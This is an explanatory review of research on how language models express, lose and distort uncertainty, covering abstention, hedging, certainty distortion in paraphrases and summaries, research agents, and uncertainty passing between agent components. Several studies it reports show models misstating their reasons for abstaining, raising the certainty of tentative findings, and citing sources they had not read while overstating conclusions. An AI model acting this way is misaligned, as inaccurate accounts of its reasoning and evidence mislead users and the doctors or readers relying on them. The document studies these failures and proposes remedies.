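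An abstention is more useful when the recipient knows whether the question was unclear or the model lacked the knowledge to answer it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions. The models could answer, abstain because the question was unclear or incomplete, or abstain because it was beyond their ability. The paper scored each model from 0 to 100 on each kind of abstention. The score combines the share of relevant cases the model recognized with how often it was right when it gave that reason.

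Most models recognized flawed questions better than their own limits. On questions that required factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognizing unclear questions and 29.0 for recognizing when it didn't know the answer. Extended reasoning sometimes made models worse at recognizing their limits. On reasoning problems, the version of Qwen3-235B trained to reason at length was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% compared with 78.9%), but it scored 0.0 for recognizing its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suspect that such training leads models to assume a solution exists and to call the question flawed when they can't find one. Reasoning at length doesn't always have this effect, since GPT-5 mini also does it and scored 89.5.

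When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had chosen "Unknown", their explanations cited a problem with the question at least 94.6% of the time, although every question had an answer. A user who believed that explanation would waste time rewriting a clear question when a second opinion might have answered it.

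## How confidence is put into words and altered by rewriting

If a model answers "40 mg" in six out of ten samples, its confidence in that dose is about 0.6. The user usually sees only one sentence, such as "The maximum dose is 40 mg" or "The maximum dose is probably 40 mg", and has to judge from the wording how likely it is to be wrong. A summarizer or editing tool may then rewrite the sentence before anyone acts on it, and each rewrite can change how confident it sounds.

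### Whether hedges match the model's own confidence

Researchers call a hedge faithful when it matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the answer is right. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the usual test, which dates from 2024. For each claim, the test compares two numbers between 0 and 1. Confidence is the share of resampled answers that do not contradict the claim, and decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between them. If 60% of resampled answers do not contradict "40 mg", the claim has a confidence of 0.6. Stated without a hedge, it has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6. If adding "probably" lowers the decisiveness to 0.7, it scores 0.9.

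A model that is nearly always confident could score well on this measure without ever hedging, so researchers give every level of confidence equal weight when they compare models. With this weighting, a model that never hedges has an average gap of 0.5 and scores only 0.5.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), Yona, Geva and Matias argue that models should hedge many of the answers they would otherwise have to withhold. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published results on factual questions, it would discard about 28%. Hedging keeps the information in those answers available and marks it as doubtful.

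Faithful hedging also requires less of a model than knowing the truth, because the hedge only has to reflect whether the model would give the same answer again. But a model that repeats a wrong dose in every sample can state it without a hedge and still be perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can remove them.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts earlier findings that models hedge often but that their hedges are a poor guide to their confidence. Those tests mostly relied on how people read the words. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) set an easier test, which a model can pass by using each word consistently. A model might write "perhaps" when it is quite sure, but a regular user could learn what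 the word meant if the model always used it that way.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by agreement among resampled answers. They treated unhedged sentences as a separate category.

A hedge's average was a fair guide to new questions from the same dataset, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it grew from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what its hedges meant on one kind of question would often misread them on another. Different hedges also had similar averages. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although the models' confidence usually ranged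 from 0 to 1.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. With unhedged sentences included, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, where 1 means the same order every time. Without them, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it held steady for one small model. With most of these models, a user can learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but not much from which hedge it is.

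Larger models used each hedge more consistently across datasets but didn't distinguish between hedges any better. Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling the model it was good at sensing its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this brought hedges closer to human usage, but here it made the hedges' average confidence levels even more alike. The experiments used short answers, so they don't cover long chains of reasoning or sentences with several hedges.

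Models can also hedge when they have little doubt. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six recent models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers that appeared after the models' training, and the search tool excluded those papers, so the right answer was no. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "no" for 98% of the questions when asked for a yes or no, but said so plainly for only 8% in its ordinary answers. Most of its other ordinary answers acknowledged that the question was open but said related work had already done most of what it asked for. The gap between yes-or-no and ordinary answers was at least 30 percentage points for all six models. When a question had been studied and the models had the relevant paper, they said so plainly 88% to 100% of the time.

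Some of the hedging could have been useful detail, since a yes-or-no question can't be answered "partly". But the models' answers included 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and an independent check found 34 of them wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

Zyskind then built each answer from a fixed template that stated the yes-or-no judgment first and used the separate paper checks to describe earlier work. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. In a version where all six models read the same papers, just asking them to begin with their judgment raised their average from 52% to 63%. The models had usually reached the right judgment but lost it when they wrote the answer.

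### One phrase, many probabilities

Readers may disagree about what a hedge means, even a faithful one. In 1951, a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Psychologists have since found that people also tend to assign a higher probability to such phrases when they describe common events, because people factor in how likely they already thought the event was. "Likely" may suggest a higher chance in a forecast of snow for January than in one for October. A doctor and a patient with different ideas of how common a disease is could therefore read different risks into the same report.

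Some organizations fix the meanings of their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

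A fixed scale keeps one author from using "likely" for 55% while another uses it for 90%, but it has much less effect on how readers interpret the word. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the wording conveyed. The volunteers' estimates were less extreme than the IPCC's official ranges, even when they could consult the scale. Printing the numbers beside the words brought the estimates closer to those ranges.

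The ranges are also wide and overlap. In the example of 1,000 scans, findings scored 0.98 and findings scored 0.80 are all "likely" on this scale, although the second group has ten times the error rate of the first. A scale with narrower bands would separate them, but only if the model chose its words from a calibrated score. The meaning of hedges shifted between datasets in Liu and Cohan's tests, so it seems safer for software to pick the word from the score and print both the word and the score.

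### Certainty distortion

A hedge can disappear when a model rewords the text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase said the disease caused the space, which could lead a doctor to treat a condition that nobody had diagnosed.

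Belem and colleagues call a change of this kind certainty distortion. If c(x) is how certain text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It has an upward part, where δ is positive, and a downward part, where δ is negative. The rate does not depend on whether the claim is true, so a rewrite that turns "may" into "does" counts as distortion even if later research proves the stronger claim right.

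Belem and colleagues tried to measure c(x) directly with several methods that score each text separately, but the scores barely changed when a sentence became more certain. They instead had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. The model chose one of five options, ranging from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted opposite verdicts as no difference.

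They checked this judge against 129 people, each of whom compared 20 of 240 pairs. The annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.34 between a typical annotator and the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts the average reader better than a single person does, but it is still imprecise. Because the annotators compared scientific findings, the check provides little evidence about how well the judge works in radiology.

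The main experiment used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained hedges. Five models paraphrased the sentences and also rewrote the scientific ones for *The New York Times* and the radiology ones for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the source.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
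|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge labeled clearly different, the rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. The judge also sometimes reports differences that aren't there. In an early test, it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs written to be equally certain. The prompt was slightly different, but the result suggests that the lowest rates in the table could be mostly noise.

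This kind of noise doesn't explain why the changes were mostly toward greater certainty. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty about as often as it lowered it on science, but three times as often on radiology. Llama was balanced on science and more often lowered certainty on radiology. Among the clear changes in news rewriting, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

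Models raised certainty most often when the original claim was tentative. In the least certain quarter of the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the findings. Some hedges disappear because the model shortens the sentence, but several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

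When Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, rewording its own previous version each time, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. In a sentence about a little fluid around the lungs, "could be" changed to "may be present" and then to "are present". If each round had independently affected a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total would have reached 67%, so some hedges seem harder to remove than others. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, which may have left more for later rounds to remove.

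Belem and colleagues did not find out why models change the certainty of claims when rewriting them. They tested whether models strengthen the claims they believe, but found no meaningful correlation between a model's belief in a claim and the change in certainty. Models may have learned the confident style of science journalism, or training on human preferences may have favored decisive answers. No direct evidence from rewriting tasks supports either explanation.

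### Prompts, settings and larger models

One remedy is to tell the model to keep the original certainty. Belem and colleagues successively added instructions to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion on the scientific sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. But about four in ten rewrites still differed from their source, so this balance does little for someone who reads only one.

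Making the model less random, by having it always choose the most probable next token, increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly because more rewrites sounded too certain.

Most of the five models in the main experiment were small and inexpensive. Larger models from the same developers did better in some cases. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 had a distortion rate of 55.7%, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version. On radiology paraphrases, size made no consistent difference. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

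Single sentences are also an artificial test, because people usually ask for a rewrite of a whole document. Another experiment used 500 whole abstracts and 800 radiology reports, and the judge matched each claim or sentence with its counterpart before comparing their certainty. Rewriting distorted the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims in the abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in the reports. In the abstracts, increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Nobody has checked this version of the judge against human readers, so these rates are less reliable than those for single sentences.

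### Summaries that widen a claim

A summary can keep hedging words such as "may" and still overstate a result by dropping the limits on who or what it applies to. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarized it as an effective and safe treatment option, without mentioning the dose or the length of the trial.

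Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalized if it referred to a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. The odds of finding such a conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. The odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of full medical articles as in summaries experts had written for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they generalized.

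Under this strict standard, "the drug lowers blood pressure" counts as broader than "the drug lowered blood pressure". The study did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, so its results show how far summaries departed from their sources but not how many claims were false. Such departures still matter to a reader who asked only for a summary. *Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that language models consistently rate unqualified scientific claims more highly than laypeople do, and suggests that models may use such claims where people would be more careful.

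Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, compared with a plain request for a summary. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The number of ChatGPT-4o summaries that contained one rose from 65 with the plain request to 80 with the request for accuracy, while the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 31 to 24. The accuracy prompt did not mention scope or certainty, which may be why it did worse than the more specific instructions in Belem and colleagues' experiment.

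The two studies also had different results for randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at the least random setting, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at that setting. The studies measured different things on different models, so a user can't assume that one setting will preserve both the scope of a claim and its certainty.

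AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations, have to condense many documents at once. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the main conclusions of reports by seven such systems. For each conclusion, one model gathered supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then rated the overstatement from 1 to 5. On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions rated 3 or higher ranged from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In a small check, a human annotator also rated only 62% of the conclusions flagged by the judge 3 or higher, so the true rates may be lower.

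The agents often had not read the sources they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, both relied on snippets from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again under different conditions. The table shows the share of conclusions rated 3 or higher.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
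| Instructions to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone did much for Luna, but together they removed more than half of the overstated conclusions for both models. An instruction to preserve qualifications can't do much if the agent has never seen them.

### Human press coverage

People also strengthen claims as they pass them on. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that the media inflate about 30% of scientific findings. Their own judge found distortion in 23.9% of journalists' versions of the scientific sentences in their study, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and aims, but it suggests that the models were not just copying the press.

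Exaggeration often starts before a journalist sees the story. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) describes a 2014 study of health research in which 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had overstated it, compared with 18% when the release had not. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the difference, but a reporter who sees only the release can't restore a missing qualifier, and neither could a model that summarizes a summary.

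Scientists may also be hedging less in their own writing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language fell by 22.8% in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive language stayed about the same. The timing is consistent with AI editing removing caution, but the field's topics and habits also changed over the same period.

### Checking a rewrite

An organization could use a second model to check that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Kaliutau tested four models in this role. He made one change to each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". The checking models saw the altered sentence in the original passage, and then in a version where another model had reworded everything around it, and should have rejected both versions.

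Rewording the rest of the passage made the change much easier to miss. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the one expression had changed, and 60 of 77 when the surrounding text was different too. In one case, it rejected a change from "often" to "always" in the original passage but approved the same change in the reworded one, describing it as "minor". The other three models also made more mistakes on the reworded passages.

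The models approved far fewer altered passages when they were given a short checklist of details to check, such as frequency, possibility and scope, and told to reject any change in certainty. DeepSeek then approved only 1 of 78 altered passages, and Gemma 4 31B, the worst of the four, went from approving 61 of 77 to 19 of 80. The study did not test how often the checklist causes a model to reject a faithful paraphrase. Frequent false rejections could make it impractical for routine editing. For claims where the exact strength matters, Kaliutau recommends keeping the original words next to the edited sentence so that a person can compare them.

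## How uncertainty gets lost between software components and AI agents

Unlike a rewritten sentence, the outputs that programs exchange often have no place for a word like "may". Many AI systems are now agents, in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using other software. Each component passes the next one a field in a record, a tool call (a request for another program to do something) or a finished answer. The next component needs a definite input, so the sender usually leaves out its uncertainty.

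Suppose a hospital agent reads a doctor's note and orders a follow-up scan. For one patient, it gives a CT scan a probability of 0.98 and an MRI 0.02. For another, it gives the CT 0.51 and the MRI 0.49. Apart from the patient's number, it sends the ordering system the same tool call both times:

order_scan(type = "CT")

If the agent's probabilities are calibrated, orders like the first are wrong 2% of the time and orders like the second are wrong 49% of the time, but the ordering system cannot treat them differently.

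Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this loss interface collapse. Let π be the probabilities the agent gives to its options, and Φ(π) the option it sends. The two patients have different probabilities, π₁ and π₂, but Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂). If the receiver calculates a risk score g from the output alone, then

g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂)),

whatever method it uses. A better checker doesn't help, because it gets the same input both times. The entropy of the agent's probabilities is 0.10 for the first patient and 0.69 for the second, which is almost the maximum for two options. After the tool call, it is 0 for both.

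### Signals that change their meaning

Adding a field for a score would distinguish the two orders, but only if the sender and receiver agree on what the score measures. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an uncertainty signal by what the doubt is about, how the recipient uses the signal, where it is available, whose doubt it expresses and who acts on it. Any of these can change when the signal moves. The paper distinguishes movement inside the model during a single request, between components of a system, and out to people and organizations.

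They illustrate this with an assistant for company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop purchase. The assistant finds passages about employees but little about contractors, and it uses this low coverage to decide whether to search again. The model then drafts an answer with some internal confidence, which the surrounding software turns into a value for deciding whether a person should review the draft. If the answer still has weak support, the employee sees a warning that the policy's coverage of contractors looks incomplete. If this happens repeatedly, an auditor may see a record that questions about contractors often need a person.

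The doubt was first about the search results, then about the draft, then about whether the employee had enough information to decide, and finally about whether the assistant suits this kind of question. A number passed through these steps could easily change meaning. If the search step reports 0.60 because it found passages for 60% of the question, the next program may read that as a 60% chance that the answer is right. Xia and colleagues treat such silent changes as the main failure to look for when one component restates a signal for another. They also warn that human oversight can't restore a signal already lost between two components.

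### Which interfaces supply token probabilities

A program could pass on the model's token probabilities as one signal of uncertainty. Developers usually get them as logarithms, called logprobs, so a probability of 0.51 appears as −0.67. Support for logprobs varies between models and has changed over time.

OpenAI's reference documentation lists logprobs as data that developers can request with a response, but the option doesn't work for every model or setting. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user wrote that logprobs are unavailable when the model reasons before answering, and so had set the reasoning effort to "none". In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user with the same setting got the 20 most likely tokens at each position from gpt-5.4, but the same request failed on gpt-5.4-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* guide lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and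 GPT-6 Luna as supporting the "none" setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If logprobs are still unavailable with reasoning, developers cannot get them from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Google has offered less access to logprobs over time. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, in July 2025. In a later report, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user said the service was refusing to return them for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had supplied them until that day. J_Kvt got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash through either of two Google interfaces, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Another developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*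 that Google's newer Interactions interface has no fields for them. Most of this evidence comes from users testing particular models on particular days, so developers have to test the exact model and settings they plan to use.

Asking for structured output, the format that other programs can use most easily, can also remove the confidence score. One user wanted logprobs as a confidence signal for classification labels, and reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned logprobs with ordinary text but an empty list when they had to fill in a fixed template of named fields.

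### Confidence laundering

When one component passes on a decision without the doubt behind it, the next component may rely on that decision more than it would have relied on the reasoning that led to it. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering. It can happen because a complete tool call looks ready to run, a filled field looks validated, and a retrieved passage looks relevant.

In one illustration, an agent has to find out where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, and the agent might be unsure which one the question refers to. It might still pass on a summary stating that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A checker could then confirm Zimmer's birthplace and approve the answer without learning that there was a second composer.

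After the handover, that checker re-estimates uncertainty by judging how risky the output looks. A receiver inherits uncertainty when the output arrives with some signal of how uncertain the sender was. Re-estimation is often useful, and it may catch errors in outputs the sender was confident about. But a receiver that has only the output can't recover how close the sender came to choosing a different one. A checker that can also read the doctor's note might notice that the note doesn't specify a scan, but it would be repeating part of the first agent's work.

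Shi and colleagues tested how much of the sender's doubt different signals preserve. They used Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, and questions from HotpotQA, the set of multi-step questions that Damani and colleagues also used. The model had to write a web search and answer from the results. Shi and colleagues ran each question 20 times and labeled it uncertain if the answers had high semantic entropy, meaning that they differed in meaning. A second component then had to predict this label from what it received:

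| Passed to the next component | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

A question's official difficulty could not replace an uncertainty signal. In a sample of 600 questions, 78% of the easy ones, 82% of the medium ones and 77% of the hard ones counted as highly uncertain.

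Those rates also make the accuracy column less impressive. If the test had a similar mix, a program that called every question uncertain would be right about 79% of the time, as often as the program that received a description. AUROC is more informative because it doesn't depend on the mix. The experiment also measured whether the sender's answers varied, not whether they were wrong, and used only one small model and one question set.

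The low result for the numerical score does not show that numbers are a poor way to communicate uncertainty. If the sender had passed on the semantic entropy, the receiver could have recovered every label, because the labels came from applying a cut-off to that number. However, the sender would have needed 20 runs per question to calculate it. In a separate comparison of several language models, receivers were less overconfident with an uncertainty signal than without one in every case.

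### Ways to carry doubt across a handover

The hospital agent could send its doubt about the CT order in five ways, which differ in what they preserve and what they demand of the receiver:

| What the agent sends | What it preserves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A score: 0.51 | How doubtful the decision is | A field for the number and agreement on its meaning |
| An explanation: "the note doesn't say which scan" | Some reasons for the doubt | A receiver that can interpret text |
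| A list of alternatives: CT 0.51, MRI 0.49 | The rival options and how close they are | Options the agent can list, and a receiver that can use the weights |
| "Undetermined" | The fact that the evidence didn't settle the matter | A third permitted value and a rule for handling it |
| An internal representation | Details that the text may leave out | Access to the model's hidden states and a receiver trained to use them |

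An explanation can include the second most likely answer and the reason for the doubt, which a score leaves out. However, a later component may remove the explanation's hedges when it rewrites the text, and a long record of explanations takes more computation at every step.

A list of weighted alternatives lets the receiver revise the decision when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the patient needs an MRI as if the patient needs a CT. For the first patient, the weights of 0.98 for CT and 0.02 for MRI become 0.98 and 0.06, or 94% and 6% after rescaling. For the second patient, 0.51 and 0.49 become 0.51 and 1.47, or 26% and 74%. CT is still the better choice for the first patient, but the second patient's order should change to MRI. A receiver that had been given only "CT" would have to guess how much the result should affect the decision.

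Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, combine such a list with internal representations. LProp's handover contains each candidate answer, its weight, and a set of numbers taken from the model's hidden states while it considered that answer. When evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the weights. In one version, the new weight is proportional to

old weight × exp(change),

where the network calculates the change from the evidence and the candidate's stored numbers. Tripling the MRI's weight corresponds to a change of 1.10.

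Shi and colleagues tested LProp on four question sets with two models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The sender had private evidence for each question, while the receiver got only the handover and evidence that appeared later. LProp gave better final answers than four other methods in all eight settings. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.003 to 0.12 on F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, by 0.08 to 0.28 in AUROC.

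LProp processed 61.2% fewer tokens on average than AUQ, which has the model reflect on its earlier doubts in writing, and 71.1% fewer than UProp, which samples alternative runs. Token counts don't capture all the time and memory LProp uses, because it also has to extract and store hidden states.

In a further test, the receiver corrected more of the sender's errors on all four question sets when it got the full handover than when it got only probabilities or a 128-token text summary. This test is better evidence for passing on internal representations than the Qwen-1.5B experiment, because it measured final answers. But the method needs hidden states, so it won't work through interfaces that supply only text or token probabilities. Developers must also fit it to a particular model with training data, and may need to refit it when that model changes. A hospital that combines models from two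 companies probably couldn't use it.

### "Undetermined" as an answer

A simpler change is to let a field hold a third value. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a small text classifier that returns YES, NO or TBD ("to be determined"). YES means the evidence supports an action, NO means it supports blocking the action, and TBD means it is insufficient for either. A TBD result might send the case to a person or start a search for more evidence.

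This differs from the usual confidence threshold because the training examples include cases labeled TBD. A classifier trained only on YES and NO might give each a probability of about 0.5 whether the evidence is contradictory, irrelevant or missing. One also trained on TBD can detect signs of insufficient evidence, such as contradictions and hedged statements, and give TBD its own probability.

The operator can still add thresholds. If the model gives YES 0.55, NO 0.05 and TBD 0.40, it would normally return YES. If the operator requires at least 0.80 for a YES or NO, the result is TBD. The thresholds are outside the model, so the operator can record and change them without retraining it.

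The classifier chose the correct label for 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. It was weakest on TBD, with an F1 score of 0.796, compared with 0.831 for YES and 0.849 for NO. Each label's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the classifier found with the share of the classifier's uses of that label that were correct. Chandrasekaran notes that each new use needs its own calibration and validation.

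The receiver must also have a rule for the third value, TBD. A program built for yes or no might record TBD as "no", which would turn missing evidence into a refusal. The receiver also needs the three probabilities, because the label alone doesn't show whether the model recognized that the evidence was insufficient or merely fell short of a threshold.

### How errors add up over several steps

Suppose an agent completes a task in five steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is

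0.95⁵ = 0.77.

At the same rate, a chain of 20 steps would succeed 36% of the time and one of 50 steps 8% of the time.

Errors in the same run often have a common cause, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the chance that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

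where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. With two steps that are each right 95% of the time, this is 0.9025 + 0.0475ρ. It rises from about 90% for independent errors to 95% when the steps always fail together.

With five steps, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the chain's success rate, but the success rates of the individual steps still set upper and lower limits on it. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the five 5% error rates add up to 25%, so the chain succeeds 75% of the time. If all five always fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time.

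A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose the agent misreads the request on 2.5% of tasks and then gets every step wrong, while its other errors are independent. If each step still has an overall success rate of 95%, each must succeed 97.4% of the time when the agent has read the request correctly. The whole chain then succeeds with probability 0.975 × 0.974⁵ = 0.86. Correlation raises the chain's success rate because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs. But those runs are harder to correct, since a later step that relies on the same misreading won't reveal the mistake.

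Whether the 95% figure can be multiplied across steps also depends on how it was measured. Lin and colleagues point out that multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact success rate for the whole run, even with correlated errors, if each rate is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. A developer can therefore multiply rates measured by testing each step with correct inputs, but not rates counted over complete runs, including those that had already gone wrong.

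A checking step can raise the success rate a lot, depending on what it catches and what happens next. The checkers in this table never reject correct work, and each failure they catch leads to one new attempt:

| Five steps, each right 95% of the time at first | Whole task right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checking | 77% |
| Half of each step's errors come from a misread request | 86% |
| Check after each step catches 80% of errors; new attempt right 95% of the time | 94% |
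| Same check; new attempt right 50% of the time | 86% |
| Check after each step catches only 20% of errors; new attempt right 95% of the time | 81% |
| One check at the end catches 80% of failures and restarts the task | 91% |

If the checker is a similar model that makes the same mistakes as the agent's model, the results could resemble the 20% row. A new attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first. If the final check stops the task instead of restarting it, the agent completes 82% of tasks and gets 5.5% of those wrong.

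### What measurements of real agents found

Calibrated confidence at every step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole result. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a task needs two steps to succeed, and a coin toss decides whether both succeed or both fail. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is calibrated on each, but multiplying the two gives 25% for a task that succeeds half the time. If heads instead makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

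Lin and colleagues looked for such correlations in real agents. In a series of linked questions, only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and its uncertainty range barely excluded zero. They found clearer correlations in both models tested on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which an agent acts and sees the result. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps underestimated the agents' reliability.

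Multiplying an agent's stated confidence across steps can overstate its chance of success. If an agent states 99% confidence at each of five steps, the product is about 95%, but if each step is independent and actually succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is about 77%. Positive correlation between steps can't explain this overestimate, because it makes the actual chance of success higher than the product of the true rates. In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

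Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, so Lin and colleagues recommend reporting calibration separately for each stage, along with the number of runs that reached it. Their results on correlation assume that an agent never repairs a failed step, but many agents do.

### Receivers that copy, correct or override

When one agent passes an answer to another, the second may copy a mistake, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the risk of error from the text of the exchange. Their method, IE-Prop, learns how the exchange affects the receiver's risk if the sender was right (δ₀) and if it was wrong (δ₁). If s is the sender's estimated risk and b reflects the evidence about the receiver alone, the receiver's estimated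 log-odds of error (the logarithm of its chance of being wrong divided by its chance of being right) are

b + (1 − s)δ₀ + sδ₁.

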